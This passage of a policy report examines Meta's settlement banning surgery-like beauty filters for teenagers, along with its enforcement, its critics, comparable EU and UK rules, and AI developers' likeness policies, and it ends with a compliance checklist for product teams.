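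New York's rules reflect how much harder it is to check ages near the cutoff. They allow errors for 15% of 17-year-olds but only 8% of 16-year-olds, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

EFF notes that the settlement sets no cap on the opposite mistake, Meta treating adults as teenagers. Adults can appeal. New users whose age hasn't been checked within 14 days count as teenagers for most purposes. But those who say they are 18 or over get a separate set of protections, so the filter ban may not apply to all unchecked users.

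It is also unclear whether parents can turn the filters back on. EFF writes that parents who supervise a teenager's account can loosen all the teen restrictions. Calvert mentions this power for hidden "like" counts but not for filters, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) simply calls the filter rule a ban.

An independent auditor will oversee Meta's compliance with the settlement, with wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general. The auditor will check whether Meta makes the changes and whether they work as intended, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces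 Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*.

The first check is fairly simple for filters, since the auditor can open a test account with a teenager's age and try the effects. The second would need information about how teenagers feel about their looks, or at least about whether they have moved to other editing apps.

### How the line compares with the research

The settlement treats edits differently depending on whether makeup could produce them, but there is little reason to think that this determines whether they are harmful. The rule would probably ban the slimming filter that Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz tested, but teenagers could still use virtual makeup like that in the AR-mirror experiments, which negatively affected some women.

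There is still a reasonable argument for the line. Someone who likes how she looks in virtual lipstick can buy a lipstick, but getting a narrower jaw may require an operation. If a filter creates a new ideal, it is better if people can achieve it cheaply and reversibly. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning adults a filter that only smooths, only reshapes, does both or does neither, then asking about their unfiltered faces and their interest in surgery.

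The exemption for animal and parody filters has somewhat better support, because the surveys that link idealising filters to worse body image found no such link for playful ones.

A rule based on makeup also can't address the worry that subtle edits prompt the most comparison. But banning those edits would have a drawback, since a teenager with acne may find relief in smoothing it over.

### The states' reasons and their critics

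The states sued Meta over much more than filters. Massachusetts alleged that Meta knew its practices could harm young people but put growth and revenue first, according to its Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes*. EPIC, a US privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. On filters, the states alleged that Meta had consulted 21 independent experts, who warned of possible severe effects on adolescents and people with eating disorders, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023).

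The states' announcements differ in how strongly they describe the evidence. Oregon's justice department wrote that features such as beauty filters and visible "like" counts "have been linked to poor mental health outcomes" in young people, which is a fair summary of the surveys. California's attorney general listed filters among features "known to be harmful", which overstates the evidence on filters, given the lack of experiments using teenagers' own faces.

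#### A vague standard

Florencia Solari, the AR technologist, told NPR that states wanting to define a beauty filter "should define what is beauty". The definition avoids part of that problem by referring to surgery and makeup instead of attractiveness. But EconoTimes notes that it leaves unclear whether modest changes to eye shape are covered. What counts as extreme makeup will also change with fashion.

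A numerical limit on how far an effect may move facial landmarks would be clearer, but it would also catch some trivial edits.

Kelly Frasier, who co-wrote a study of social media and adolescents' body image, told NPR that where to draw the line on filters is the wrong question. She expects filters to become obsolete within a few years as teenagers use AI to create whole fake worlds around themselves, and would rather see broader rules on AI for minors. Her forecast may be wrong, but a rule written for filters can already be unclear when applied to typed requests.

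#### Disagreement between states

David Greene, a lawyer at EFF, asked NPR what happens if one state accepts eyebrow lifting and another doesn't. The committee of attorneys general and the use of a single letter from all the states should reduce the risk of such disagreements. But a state can go to court at once if it believes public health or safety requires immediate action. Meta's easiest response would be to apply the strictest state's view everywhere, which would make the ban wider than most states intended.

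#### Age checks

EFF's main objection is that everyone, including adults, must go through an age check to enforce rules for teenagers. It says this threatens privacy and anonymity. The settlement requires Meta to delete most of the data collected for the checks within a "reasonable" time, but sets no firm deadline. Meta may keep some records about the checks for longer.

Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* welcomes many of the changes but argues that young people's protection shouldn't depend on what a company claims to know about each child's age. More accurate age checks would help with this but worsen the privacy problem EFF raises. A company could avoid both problems by removing surgery-like filters for everyone, but adults would lose them too. Turning them off by default for everyone would take less away from adults, but determined teenagers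 could turn them back on.

#### Free expression

Zweifel-Keegan thinks a legislature would almost certainly never attempt such a detailed rule about content. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can impose, but a company can still agree to restrictions on its own service. Calvert lists the same point among the criticisms of the settlement, since critics dislike the states using a lawsuit to get what they could not get through a law.

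EFF's free-speech case is mostly about terms other than the one on filters. It fears that states will press Meta to hide posts about abortion or sexual health from teenagers, and losing those would be much more serious than losing a nose filter. A US law that copied the filter definition could also be challenged in court, so other companies shouldn't assume that such a law is coming soon. However, Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that about two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to strengthen online protections for minors.

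### European rules

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online apply to platforms that minors can use, except those run by small and very small companies. For minors' accounts, the Commission recommends turning off by default any filters associated with negative effects on body image, self-esteem or mental health. It also asks platforms not to nudge minors into weakening their default settings.

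The guidelines don't bind companies directly, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act. A platform that ignores them needs another convincing way to meet that duty.

The European Commission asks for a default, which a teenager may be able to change, while Meta's settlement requires a ban. Unlike the settlement, the Commission sorts filters by their possible effects on people, so its approach could in principle cover smoothing filters. Sorting by effect fits the purpose better but is harder to apply, because platforms have to use studies that disagree and mostly involve adults to decide which filters are associated with harm.

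Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output as AI-generated or altered, in a form that software can detect. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the picture are exempt. A new AI portrait would almost certainly need a mark and light skin smoothing probably wouldn't, but it's less clear whether a reshaped face would.

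The Act also requires businesses to disclose deepfakes they make with AI. Its definition of a deepfake includes a manipulated image of a real person that would falsely appear authentic, so a company that uses AI headshots on its staff page may need to disclose that. People who edit selfies for purely personal reasons don't have this duty.

These duties are binding. The Act set 2 August 2026 as their start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed extra time for generators already on sale, so a team with an older product should check which date applies. The rules are meant to prevent deception and preserve trust in information, not to improve body image, and the experiments on labels suggest that they won't do much for it.

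### Psychologists, advertisers and AI developers

The American Psychological Association's 2023 health advisory recommends that adolescents limit their use of social media for comparing their looks with other people's. It cites research that links such comparison, and paying a lot of attention to one's own photos, to poorer body image, disordered eating and symptoms of depression, particularly in girls. The association's 2025 advisory on AI calls for protection against the misuse of young people's likenesses. Neither advisory is legally binding or sets a limit on filter strength, but the first gives product teams a reason to avoid features that rank faces or invite users to inspect their own.

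The UK's clearest rule on beauty filters concerns advertising. In February 2021 the Advertising Standards Authority ruled against two tanning brands over influencers' filtered posts. Advertisers and influencers may not use a filter in an advertisement for a beauty product if the filter is likely to exaggerate the product's effects. A smoothing filter in a foundation advertisement would probably break the rule, but a filter that adds a party hat would not. Norway would require a label on the smoothed picture, but in the UK a label wouldn't necessarily make a misleading picture acceptable.

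The authority can have advertisements withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to official enforcers, although it isn't a government body. Its decisions depend on whether an advertisement misleads buyers, so it doesn't need evidence that filters affect body image. Separate rules in force since May 2022 prohibit aiming advertisements for cosmetic procedures at under-18s. A clinic that offers a branded filter to preview lip fillers should consider those rules too, because the filter might count as an advertisement, depending on the details.

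AI developers set their own conditions for editing pictures of real people. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans deceptive impersonation and intimate images made without consent. These terms bind customers by contract, but developers can change them at any time, so a team should read the current version before launch.

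These policies protect people from what others might do with their pictures. They do little for someone who uploads her own selfie and gets back a thinner face. A portrait app could comply with them all and still make every customer look more attractive without disclosing it.

### A checklist for a team

The items are in the order a team would normally reach them. An item marked "judgement" goes beyond what any rule requires or any study has tested.

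1. Find out which rules apply. The filter ban binds only Meta, in the settling states, from 27 February 2027. The Commission's guidelines matter to most platforms that minors in the EU can use.

2. Measure what the feature does to a varied set of faces, including changes in skin tone. The landmark measurements of Bold Glamour provide a method for shape, and *IrisMix* one for skin. For a generative tool, run each request many times. Doing this before launch is a judgement, but nobody can apply the settlement's definition without knowing what an effect changes.

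3. Sort the effects into playful, makeup-like and structural ones. The settlement's definition, as EFF reproduces it, is the best starting point. Treating doubtful cases as structural is a judgement.

4. Decide what teenagers can use. Meta must block cosmetic procedure filters for them in the settling states. For any other company, blocking structural edits is a judgement based on caution.

5. Turn appearance edits off by default. The Commission recommends this for minors when filters are associated with harm, and Google's 2020 guidance recommends it for everyone. Starting the strength slider at zero when someone turns an edit on is a judgement.

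6. Name each edit after what it does, such as "smooth skin". Google's guidance recommends neutral names, though their benefit is untested.

7. If access depends on age, collect as little data as possible and give people a way to appeal. Meta's settlement requires an appeal process and limits on the data. Choosing a less intrusive check over a slightly more accurate one is a judgement.

8. Stop generative tools from changing faces when nobody asked. For edited photos, use Ilyosbekov's method of pasting the edited area back onto the original. For wholly new portraits, check the likeness before delivery, which is a judgement.

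9. Ask for consent before editing someone else's picture, and mark generated images. Developers' policies cover the first and the AI Act the second. Telling users exactly what the software changed is a judgement, and is worth testing first on people who are unhappy with their looks.

10. Keep exaggerating filters out of beauty advertising. The UK rule requires this, and Norway, France and Israel have labelling laws of their own.

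11. Try the feature on consenting adults before a wide release, with about 400 people each using the real filter, a colour-only filter and no filter. The number comes from the 16/d² rule for a small effect. Running the trial at all is a judgement, as no rule described here requires one.

12. Before launch, write down which result would lead the team to weaken or withdraw the feature. This is a judgement too. Afterwards, survey everyone who has access to the feature, including people who never turn it on, and ask which other editing apps they use.
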